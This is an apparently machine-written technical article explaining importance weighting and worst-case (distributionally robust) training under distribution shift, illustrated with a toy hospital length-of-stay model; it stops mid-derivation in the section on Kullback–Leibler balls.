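# Importance weighting and worst-case training under distribution shift, with and without target data

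## Source, target and what is known about the target

Distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning model is used on data that follow a different probability distribution from its training data. The training distribution is called the source, and the distribution in use is called the target. For example, a model may be trained on patients from one hospital and used in another. Two standard remedies are importance weighting and worst-case training. Importance weighting multiplies each source example's loss by the ratio of its input's probability in the target to that input's probability in the source, so that the weighted source data represent the target. Worst-case training, also called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions near the source, in the hope that the set includes the target.

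Importance weighting in its modern form goes back to Shimodaira (2000). Distributional shift became an established topic in AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed it among five practical research problems about accidents and discussed importance weighting as one response, limited by its variance.

In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) mention several causes of distribution shift: biased collection of the training sample, environments that change over time, and new measuring equipment. Their example of a changing environment is a model that forecasts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and fails as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

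### Loss, expected loss and ordinary training

Write $x$ for an input (a patient's age, a chest X-ray), $y$ for the correct output, and $h$ for a model, which turns $x$ into a prediction $h(x)$. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction is. The quantity that matters is the expected loss, the average over an entire distribution $P$:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

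With $S$ for the source and $T$ for the target, $R_S(h)$ is the source loss and $R_T(h)$ the target loss. Nobody can compute either one exactly, because nobody holds the whole distribution. Developers hold $n$ labelled examples from the source, and they choose the model with the lowest average loss on those:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

This is ordinary training. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "risk" being the statistician's word for expected loss.

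Kimura and Hino (2024) give the justification in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. For any fixed model $h$, each term in the sum has expectation $R_S(h)$, so the average does too, and it converges to $R_S(h)$ as $n$ grows. This argument does not involve the target. That is harmless if source and target are the same, but if they differ, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the source risk rather than the target risk.

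A toy hospital makes the size of the problem visible. Younger patients stay exactly 2 days and older patients exactly 6, with no noise. The model is deliberately crude: it predicts a single number $a$ for everybody, and its loss is the squared error, the square of the gap between $a$ and the actual stay. In the source, 20% of patients are older. The source loss is then

$$R_S(a) = 0.8\,(a-2)^2 + 0.2\,(a-6)^2$$

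Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 2.8$, the mean stay, since the mean always minimizes squared error. The loss at that point is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 10.24 = 2.56. If the source sample is large enough that the older group makes up almost exactly 20% of it, ordinary training returns 2.8.

Now send the model to a hospital where a share $q$ of the patients are older. Expected squared error always splits into the squared distance from the mean plus the variance, so

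$$R_T(a) = \big(a-(2+4q)\big)^2 + 16\,q(1-q)$$

The best single prediction is $2 + 4q$. The second term is the loss that remains at that prediction, and the first term is the excess loss. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines excess loss in general as a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss any model in its class could reach on that distribution.

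| Share of older patients in the target | Best single prediction | Lowest reachable loss | Loss of 2.8 | Excess loss of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 20% (same as source) | 2.8 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.00 | 5.44 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 2.56 | 8.32 | 5.76 |

When 50% of patients are older, the true loss is more than twice the 2.56 expected from the source data, and at 80% it is more than three times as large. In the 5% row the loss drops to 1.12, so a manager who watches only the average error would conclude that the move went well, even though a prediction of 2.2 would have done better than 2.8. Raw loss combines how hard the target is to predict with how badly the model suits it. Excess loss measures only the second part, which a better choice of $a$ could reduce.

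Much of the trouble here arises because the model predicts one number for both age groups. That number has to be a compromise, and under ordinary training it depends on the source's age mix. A model that took age as an input would learn "2 if younger, 6 if older" from the source and make no errors at any value of $q$. Such a model is well-specified, meaning that its class contains the true relation between input and output.

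### What can change between source and target

A joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), the distribution of inputs changes, while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and is then used on cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

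Under label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, while the distribution of inputs given the output stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

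Conditional shift, also called concept shift, means that the distribution of the output given the input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the same drink may have different correct labels in two states.

Label shift usually also changes the conditional distribution of the label given the input. Suppose the only input is whether a patient coughs, and 80% of pneumonia patients cough, compared with 10% of everybody else. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.8% of those who cough have it. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 30% of those who cough have it. A developer who noticed only that more people were coughing and assumed covariate shift would keep the 0.8% estimate and miss the outbreak. As a rule of thumb, covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the output, and label shift where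 the output causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

In the toy hospital, which has no noise, age determines length of stay and length of stay determines age, so a change in the age mix is both covariate shift and label shift. The textbook section notes that this can happen with deterministic labels in general.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose, as the textbook section does, that the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". Someone who sees only the new pictures, without labels, cannot tell that anything has changed. A milder version of the problem arises in the hospital example if the target has 50% older patients and also a new discharge policy that sends them home after 4 days instead of 6. The best prediction there is 3 days. A developer who knows the new age mix but not the policy will predict 4 days, with an excess loss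 of 1. The old prediction of 2.8 days, which ignores the target, has an excess loss of only 0.04. So correcting for the age shift can be worse than doing nothing if the assumption that nothing else changed is false. Amodei and colleagues had this in mind when they called the covariate-shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable", and worried that it could lead to silent failures.

Besides covariate shift, the source must also contain the kinds of input that the target contains, a condition called overlap. The textbook section gives a first-hand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from sick patients, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated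 to the disease. The data included no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear. According to the section, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem, and the company had wasted a significant sum.

Without overlap, the distinction between covariate and conditional shift becomes unclear. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, explain that if the source has no inputs of some kind, any distribution of outputs for those inputs is consistent with the source. The question of whether that distribution changed in the target then has no answer. They compare outputs at nearby source and target inputs rather than identical ones, which gives a definite quantity that depends on what counts as near.

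### Three levels of knowledge about the target

How much a developer can do about a shift depends on what they know about the target before the model goes into use.

In the most favourable case considered here, the developer knows the target's distribution of inputs or can sample from it. A sample of target inputs without correct outputs is called unlabelled target data, and it is often easy to collect. A hospital knows its patients' ages when they arrive, for example, but learns how long they stayed only when they leave. Importance weighting is meant for this case, because its weights come from comparing source inputs with target inputs, without using target outputs.

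Sometimes the developer has only a few summary facts about the target, such as the mean of a variable or the proportion of people in a subgroup. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) address this case in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*. They say it is common in healthcare and finance, where privacy rules and limits on data sharing prevent the release of individual records. In the toy hospital, the share of older patients gives as much information as the full admissions list, since there are only two ages. Real inputs are more complicated. If half the patients are older and half live alone, all the older ones might live alone, or none might, and the two published shares are not enough to tell which. Neither of the two methods in its plain form is a natural fit for this level of information.

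With the least information, the developer has only source data. Importance weighting is impossible here because its weights are ratios of target to source density, and the target density is unknown. Worst-case training is designed for this case. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) offers worst-case guarantees against unforeseen shifts without any target data. Such guarantees require an assumption about how far the target may differ from the source. *Rural Readiness* (2026) describes restricting this difference as the dominant way to generalise to an unseen target. In worst-case training, the restriction is an ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the method takes the maximum loss. The radius of the set determines how far it extends from the source.

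Researchers often call the problem domain adaptation when they have target data and domain generalisation when they have none. Tamang and colleagues also include a setting in which some target examples have correct outputs. A developer with enough of these examples can estimate the target loss directly and has less need for importance weighting or worst-case training.

The two methods also have different standards of success, which makes comparing them slightly awkward. Kostin and colleagues describe adaptation as treating the target as one fixed distribution, and generalisation as guarding against a whole class of possible targets. Guarding against the worst member of a class may hurt performance on the actual target, and someone who has data from that target has less reason to accept that drop in performance.

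In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) argue that adaptation methods often lack worst-case guarantees, while worst-case training centred on the source ignores what the developer knows about the target. The worst-case loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the target loss only if the target lies inside the ambiguity set. For the toy hospital, somebody therefore has to decide in advance how small or large the share of older patients could plausibly be. A source sample with 20% older patients cannot settle that, however big it is.

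## Reweighting source data toward a known target

Suppose the toy hospital's model is moving to a hospital where 40% of patients are older, and the developer knows that share from the admissions list. They have no lengths of stay from the new hospital. They do have plenty from the old one, for both age groups, only in the wrong proportions, and weights can repair the proportions. Older patients make up 40% of the target and 20% of the source, so each older source patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. Each younger one gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Out of every 100 source patients, the 80 younger ones now count as 60 and the 20 older ones as 40. The weighted source loss is

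$$0.8\times 0.75\,(a-2)^2+0.2\times 2\,(a-6)^2=0.6\,(a-2)^2+0.4\,(a-6)^2$$

The right-hand side is the target loss, which reaches its minimum of 3.84 at $a = 3.6$. The old prediction of 2.8 would have a target loss of 4.48, so the weights remove an excess loss of 0.64, even though the developer has seen no stays from the new hospital.

### Why the weighted average equals the target loss

Nothing in this depends on hospitals or squared error. Write $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ for the importance weight. If inputs and outputs take separate values, the expected loss is a sum (for densities, replace it with an integral):

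$$R_T(h)=\sum_{x,y}P_T(x)\,P_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)$$

$$=\sum_{x,y}P_T(x)\,P_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)$$

$$=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_S\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,]$$

The second line replaces $P_T(y\mid x)$ with $P_S(y\mid x)$, which is valid only under covariate shift. The third line multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$, which requires overlap because the denominator is zero for any target input that the source lacks. The remaining steps are algebra. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, state the result with these two conditions and credit it to Shimodaira.

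A further premise comes in when somebody wants to use the identity on data. The developer then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

and for that they need the number $w(x_i)$ for every source example. A useful check falls out of the definition: the source average of the true weights is always 1, as 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 is here.

The trick comes from importance sampling, for which Kimura and Hino cite a 1951 work. When a distribution is hard to draw from, importance sampling draws from an easier one and weights the draws. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) applied this to fitting predictive models. Its motivating cases were sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions observed often follow a different mix from the population. Shimodaira proved that with large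 samples the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, as the one-number hospital model is. When the model is well specified, equal weights are best, which is ordinary training.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled target data

With two age groups, the developer gets the weights by counting. Counting doesn't work for chest X-rays, because no two are identical. The developer needs only the ratio of target density to source density for each example, so estimating the two densities separately and dividing is more work than necessary. Density estimation is also hard when inputs have many dimensions, and Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006) point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the source density, which is the denominator, can produce very large weights.

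One way to get the ratio is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Pool $n_S$ source inputs with $n_T$ target inputs, mark each with its origin, and train the classifier to output $p(x)$, the probability that an input $x$ from the pool came from the source. Around any given $x$, the source contributes inputs in proportion to $n_S P_S(x)$ and the target in proportion to $n_T P_T(x)$, so

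$$p(x)=\frac{n_S P_S(x)}{n_S P_S(x)+n_T P_T(x)}\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\left(\frac{1}{p(x)}-1\right)$$

Bickel and colleagues derive this formula with the sample sizes included. *Lecture 4* (2024) of the University of Pennsylvania's course on trustworthy machine learning gives the version for equal sample sizes, where the first factor is 1.

If the hospital example has 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, the pool contains 200 older patients from each hospital, so $p$ is 1/2 for an older patient and the weight is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. The pool also contains 800 younger patients from the source and 300 from the target, so $p$ is 8/11 for a younger patient and the weight is 2 × (11/8 − 1) = 0.75. Without the factor $n_S/n_T$, the weights would be 1 and 0.375. The prediction would still be 3.6, because halving every weight doesn't move the minimum, but the estimated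 target loss would be half the true one.

The classifier has to output accurate probabilities here, which is a stronger requirement than guessing the origin correctly. For a source example with a true $p$ of 0.02, an output of 0.01 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99 with equal sample sizes. According to the Pennsylvania lecture, accuracy near 50% on a balanced pool suggests a small shift, provided the classifier is flexible enough to find a difference, and high accuracy means a large one. A classifier that correctly separates the two samples with full confidence gives every source example a weight of zero, leaving no data to train on.

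Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang and colleagues, finds the weights without a classifier, choosing them so that the weighted average of the source inputs equals the average of the target inputs. For a single feature, "is older", with a source average of 0.2 and a target average of 0.4, requiring the weights to average 1 as well gives 2 and 0.75 again. Matching the averages of a few features does not in general make the whole distributions match, so the method maps each input to a very large set of features through a kernel, a function that measures similarity between two inputs. With a suitable kernel, two distributions with the same average feature vector are identical. The method finds the weights by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, with a cap on each weight and a requirement that the weights average about 1.

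Huang and colleagues tested kernel mean matching on benchmark datasets with deliberately biased selection. It beat ordinary training in all 23 experiments and was the most accurate of three methods in 13. The third method used the true selection probabilities, so in some experiments estimated weights beat the correct ones. The toy hospital shows how this can happen. Suppose a source sample of 100 patients contains 25 older ones by chance. The true weights of 2 and 0.75 then overcount the older group and give a prediction of about 3.9. Weights estimated from the actual sample are 1.6 and 0.8, and they give 3.6. Because Huang and colleagues created each shift by subsampling a single dataset, these results are evidence about the estimator more than about naturally occurring shifts.

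Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, proposed a different objective. They write the weight as a function $\hat w(x)$, a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs, each with a coefficient of at least zero. Multiplying the source density by $\hat w$ gives an estimate of the target density, and they pick the coefficients that bring this estimate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. After they drop a term that does not depend on $\hat w$, the problem is

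$$\max_{\hat w}\ \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\log \hat w(x_j^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\hat w(x_i^S)=1$$

So the weights should be large where target inputs lie, while averaging 1 over the source inputs. For the hospital, this means maximising 0.6 log $w_{\text{younger}}$ + 0.4 log $w_{\text{older}}$ subject to 0.8 $w_{\text{younger}}$ + 0.2 $w_{\text{older}}$ = 1, which gives $w_{\text{younger}}$ = 0.75 and $w_{\text{older}}$ = 2.

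This method can be tuned without using up labelled source examples, which are usually scarce. Sugiyama and colleagues choose the width of the bumps by holding out some target inputs and checking the average log weight on them. Kernel mean matching in its original form can't be tuned this way because it gives weights only at the source points, not at held-out target inputs.

The weights for the toy hospital don't need to be very accurate. If the developer estimates the age mix from 100 target patients, the share is typically off by about 5 percentage points and the prediction by about 0.2 days, and the expected excess loss is about 0.04. Sufficiently accurate weights are much harder to get for real inputs. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) concludes that no efficient method can estimate an unknown function's target average from labelled source samples and unlabelled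 target samples without assuming some regularity of the function or of the two densities. For instance, Sugiyama and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the true ratio has an upper limit. Two bell curves with the same centre violate this assumption when the target's is wider, although they overlap everywhere. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses this case. Very large weights also make the weighted average noisy, even when they are correct.

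### Choosing between models with weighted cross-validation

Developers usually train several models and compare them by cross-validation, which means setting part of the labelled data aside, training on the rest, and measuring the loss on the part set aside. Under covariate shift, the held-out examples also come from the source, so their average loss doesn't estimate the loss on the target. A developer who compared 2.8 with 3.6 on held-out source patients would find losses of 2.56 and 3.20 and go back to 2.8, undoing the correction. Weighting the held-out losses changes them to 4.48 and 3.84, so the developer would choose 3.6.

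Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that this works in general. Their estimate, with one example held out at a time, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)\,\ell(h_{-j}(x_j),y_j)$$

where $h_{-j}$ is the model trained without example $j$. The held-out example is independent of $h_{-j}$, so the reweighting identity applies to it, and the expectation of the sum is the target loss of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof puts no condition on the loss, the model or the training procedure. It does assume that the weights are finite and that the developer knows them.

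Their demonstration fits a straight line to a curved function. The source inputs centre on 1 and the target inputs on 2, so the line has to fit a region with few training examples. They ran the experiment 1,000 times with 150 training examples each, choosing the strength of the weighting on a scale from none to full. The average test error was 0.077 when they chose the strength by weighted cross-validation and 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation. Choosing it by the test error itself, which is impossible in practice, gave 0.069. The error rose only slightly when they estimated the densities using 100 unlabelled target inputs, though one-dimensional inputs are about the easiest case for density estimation.

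Weighted cross-validation cannot choose between ways of estimating the weights, because it needs the weights first. Kimura and Hino report that in Kouw and Loog's experiments, various weighted estimates were consistently below the true target loss. This is compatible with the proof, because the estimates can still be right on average. If a few rare source examples carry most of the weight, most samples miss them and give too low an estimate, while the occasional sample that includes them gives one that is far too high. A developer has only one sample, so in that case the estimate will probably be too low. Still, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) lists weighted cross-validation as one of two common ways to set the strength of weighting, alongside an information criterion that goes back to Shimodaira.

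### Weighting in a learned representation

Importance weights correct for every difference between source and target inputs, even those that don't matter for the prediction. Suppose the new hospital admits 90% of its patients through an online form and the old one 50%, and that use of the form is unrelated to age or length of stay. The correct weight for an older source patient is now 3.6 with the form and 0.4 without it, and for a younger one 1.35 with it and 0.15 without it. The expected loss is unchanged, but the weights vary far more.

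Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, reweight source data in three stages. They first train a neural network on labelled source data to compress each input into a short representation that keeps what predicts the output. Then they train a classifier to tell source representations from target ones and turn its outputs into weights. Finally, they train the predictor on the representations with those weights.

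If the representation keeps everything relevant to the output, the weighted loss still equals the target loss. Each new weight is the average of the old weights over all source inputs that share a representation, which returns the hospital's weights to 2 and 0.75. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with true weights, this averaging never increases the variance of the weighted loss. If the representation discarded age, however, all patients would have the same representation, every weight would be 1, and the prediction would return to 2.8.

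The method had higher accuracy than three variants on all six datasets tested, two synthetic and four real. On the synthetic dataset Moon it reached 91.1%, against 84.8% with the same kind of representation and no weights. Weights computed from the raw inputs lowered accuracy to 81.6%. On Office-Caltech, which has photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, the method beat the unweighted variant by about two points.

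However, when the networks started from features already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary training beat the weighted method on three of the four Office-Caltech targets, by 95.8% to 85.9%, 87.5% to 76.9% and 100% to 83.4%. Jiao and colleagues concede that covariate shift is not guaranteed on this dataset. Good general-purpose features seem to have helped much more than the weights did.

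### When the outputs change too

If older patients still make up 40% of the new hospital's patients but stay 8 days instead of 6, the best single prediction becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 days. Reweighting still gives 3.6, because the weights depend only on age and the age mix hasn't changed.

The reweighted prediction has an excess loss of 0.64, compared with 2.56 for the unweighted prediction of 2.8. This improvement is partly luck. When older patients make up 40% of the target, reweighting beats ordinary training if they stay more than 5 days, but does worse if a new policy sends them home sooner. The weighted estimate of the target loss is more worrying, because it stays at 3.84 when the true loss is 9.28, so weighted cross-validation would not reveal the problem.

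Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the covariate-shift premise fails. They selected training cases from a breast cancer dataset by diagnosis, keeping 10% of one class and 90% of the other, and kernel mean matching still did better than ordinary training. This is probably because the measurements in that dataset nearly determine the diagnosis, so changing the mix of diagnoses is almost the same as changing only the distribution of inputs, as in the noise-free hospital. The result is encouraging for mild violations of the premise, but it doesn't apply to the 8-day case, where the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

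When both inputs and outputs change, importance weighting can use the joint ratio $P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y)$ as its weight. The identity then holds without the covariate-shift assumption, but the method needs some labelled target data. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume a small labelled sample from the target and a much larger source sample. They update the weights for each mini-batch during training by comparing the network's internal features or its losses on the two samples. An earlier version of the method solved a full kernel mean matching problem for every batch, while theirs takes a few steps from the previous weights, typically one, each requiring little computation.

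Even this would not work in the toy hospital example, because no older source patient stayed 8 days, so the joint weight for that case divides by zero. If 10% of older source patients had stayed 8 days, that group would be 2% of the source and 40% of the target, and each source patient in it would get a weight of 20.

### When a group is missing from the source

Now suppose the new hospital has a children's ward. Of its patients, 10% are children, 50% are younger adults and 40% are older adults, and the source contains no children. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger adults and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for older adults. For children the weight would be 0.1/0, and there is no child's record to apply it to. Minimizing the weighted training loss, 0.5(a − 2)² + 0.4(a − 6)², gives a prediction of about 3.8 days, which leaves the children out. If children stay $z$ days, the best prediction is 3.4 +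 0.1$z$. A better weighting scheme would not help, because the source has no information about $z$.

The weights average 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 over the source data, and the missing 0.1 is the children's share of the target. A developer could notice this shortfall, but direct ratio estimation forces the average to 1 and hides it. Sugiyama and colleagues assume that the source density is positive everywhere.

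A developer has to extrapolate to say anything about the missing group. The Pennsylvania lecture gives the example of a straight-line model, which is also right where there are no data if the true relation is linear. The lecturer adds that this rarely holds in practice. If the loss changes only gradually with the input, the target loss can be bounded by the source loss plus a term that grows with the distance between the two input distributions, even without overlap. The lecturer recommends this bound only for evaluating a model, because in the lecture's version the extra term is the same for every model and so cannot help to choose between them.

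### Without a target sample

The identity holds for every target that the source covers, including targets nobody has seen yet, but none of the methods for estimating the weights work without target inputs. The classifier would have only one class to train on, kernel mean matching would have no target mean to match, and the objective of Sugiyama and colleagues, which averages over target inputs, would be undefined.

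Bickel and colleagues describe a related case that needs no separate target sample, in which the source is selected from the target population and selection depends only on the inputs. Lenders, for example, learn whether applicants repay only if they give them a loan, but they keep the applications they rejected. The correct weight for each selected case is then proportional to one over its probability of selection, which a developer can estimate by comparing selected with rejected cases. If recruitment records show that a study enrolled 80% of the younger patients in a population and 30% of the older ones, the weights for younger and older patients are in the ratio 1/0.8 to 1/0.3, or 0.75 to 2. This is the ratio for a population with 40% older patients and a source with 20%.

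Without such records, a developer can still guess a target. For example, they might assume that 40% of the next hospital's patients will be older, use weights of 0.75 and 2, and get 3.6 by the same arithmetic as before. If the true share is 50%, the guess cuts the excess loss from 1.44 to 0.16. If it is 5%, the guess raises the excess loss from 0.36 to 1.96. The guess reduces the loss only when the true share is above 30%. More source data would make the 2-day and 6-day estimates more precise, but the 40% would remain an assumption.

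## Minimising worst-case loss when the target is unseen

A developer with no target data can guess that 40% of the next hospital's patients will be older, but the model's performance there will depend on how accurate the guess is. Worst-case training replaces the guess with a range, such as all hospitals where at most 40% of patients are older.

The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

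### The objective and its guarantee

Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the ambiguity set. Worst-case training solves

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ R_Q(h)$$

For a given model $h$, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss over the distributions $Q$ in the set, which is the model's worst-case loss. The outer minimum selects the model with the smallest worst-case loss.

If the target $T$ is in $\mathcal{U}$, then $R_T(h)$ is at most the worst-case loss of $h$, because the worst-case loss is the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$. This holds for any model, including one from ordinary training. Worst-case training gives the smallest such bound, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

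The guarantee holds whichever part of the distribution shifts, as long as the target is in the set. It is quite weak, though, because it bounds the target loss but does not ensure that the model will beat ordinary training on the actual target. In practice the developer has only a sample from the source to build the set around, so the bound also has an estimation error, which tends to be larger than in ordinary training.

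### An adversary who picks the weights

Many ambiguity sets limit how much the probabilities of examples may change. Let $L(x,y)=Q(x,y)/S(x,y)$ be the ratio of an example's probability under $Q$ to its probability under the source $S$. An f-divergence is the average of $f(L)$ over the source, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The divergence is zero when $Q$ equals the source, and $f(L)$ usually grows as $L$ moves away from 1. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ whose divergence from the source is at most the radius $\rho$.

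Multiplying and dividing by the source probability, as in importance weighting, turns the expected loss under $Q$ into a weighted source average. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\max_{L\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_S[L\,\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_S[L]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_S[f(L)]\le\rho$$

Without target data, worst-case training minimises the loss under the weights that make the current model's average loss as high as the constraints allow. Examples with high losses get large weights, and the weights change whenever the model does. In importance weighting, a target sample determines the weights, which do not depend on the model's predictions. Duchi and Namkoong describe the worst-case method as "importance-weighted loss minimization without a known target domain".

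An adversary who can only reweight the source can't add cases the source lacks, since zero times any weight is still zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, and the chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Kuhn and colleagues show that because both functions grow faster than $t$, any distribution with probability on a point the source lacks is infinitely far from it. The hospital with a children's ward, where 10% of patients are children and the source has none, is therefore outside both sets at any finite radius.

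Total variation distance is an exception among the common divergences. Its function, $\tfrac12|t-1|$, grows only in proportion to $t$, so a ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary put 10% of the probability on any point, even one absent from the source, and it will choose the point with the highest possible loss. If hospital stays can last 30 days, a prediction of 2.8 has a possible loss of about 740, and a tenth of that far outweighs the loss from the source. Many authors therefore restrict the ball to points that the source contains, which rules the children out again.

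### Every subpopulation above a minimum share

One divergence-type set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source, which is the same as capping each weight at $1/\alpha$. The worst-case loss is then the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the source with the highest loss. This quantity is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) and has long been used in finance. *DORO* (2021) treats it as a way to protect subpopulations when the developer doesn't know which subpopulation each example belongs to.

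Suppose the developer of the toy hospital's model wants protection for any subpopulation of at least half the source, which caps the weights at 2. Older patients are 20% of the source, so their share can rise to at most 40%. It can also fall to zero, because younger patients make up more than half the source. For any prediction below 4, older patients have the higher loss, and the adversary doubles their weight. The worst-case loss is then the loss at a hospital with 40% older patients, which reaches its minimum of 3.84 at $a=3.6$. For predictions above 4, the adversary selects only younger patients, and the worst-case loss is $(a-2)^2$, which is more than 4. Worst-case training therefore returns 3.6.

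Reweighting gave the same prediction, with the same weights of 0.75 and 2, for a hospital known to have 40% older patients. In that case the weights came from an admissions list, but here they come from setting $\alpha$ to one half and from the fact that 40% older patients is the hardest mix the set allows for a model that predicts a single number.

Worst-case training gives the developer an upper bound on the loss for any target in the chosen set. If the share of older patients is anywhere from 0 to 40%, predicting 3.6 gives a loss of at most 3.84, whereas the ordinary prediction of 2.8 can give a loss of up to 4.48. If half the patients are older, the target is outside the set, and predicting 3.6 gives a loss of 4.16, which exceeds the bound. If nothing shifts, predicting 3.6 gives a loss of 3.20 instead of 2.56, and the choice of $\alpha$ determines how much extra loss to accept in this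 case in return for the bound.

Maximising over every subpopulation sounds hard to do on a computer. Fortunately, a dual formula, which replaces a maximisation with an equivalent minimisation, gives the same number:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(h)=\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values count as zero, so a loss below the threshold $\eta$ has zero excess. The formula multiplies the average excess by $1/\alpha$ and adds $\eta$. The best threshold is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. At a prediction of 3.6, younger patients have a loss of 2.56 and older ones 5.76. The worst half consists of all the older patients and some younger ones, so the threshold is 2.56. The excess is 3.2 for 20% of patients and zero for the others, so the formula gives 2.56 + 2 × 0.2 × 3.2 = 3.84.

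The formula lets the developer optimise one extra number along with the model instead of searching over infinitely many distributions.

### Reweighting toward the hardest target

Worst-case training matches reweighting in the hospital example because of a more general result. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and the ambiguity set and the set of models are convex and compact, then the worst-case solution also minimises the ordinary expected loss under one distribution in the ambiguity set. Worst-case training is then importance weighting toward a target that nobody observed. The result is of little use as a shortcut, because the developer has to solve the worst-case problem to find that target.

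The equivalence between worst-case training and importance weighting can fail when the loss is not convex. Suppose there are two training examples and three candidate models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two examples, model B has 1 and 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. Worst-case training picks C. But for any weights that sum to 1, either A or B has an average loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never picks C. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with the same worst-case losses, 0.6 for the robust solution and 1.0 for any weighted one. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no fixed weights that reproduce a robust network.

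### Smoother weights in a Kullback–Leibler ball

The CVaR adversary is blunt, giving examples above the threshold the maximum weight and those below it none. (Only examples exactly at the threshold get something in between, like the younger patients above.) In a Kullback–Leibler ball the weights rise smoothly with the loss. Kuhn and colleagues derive the dual, which simplifies to

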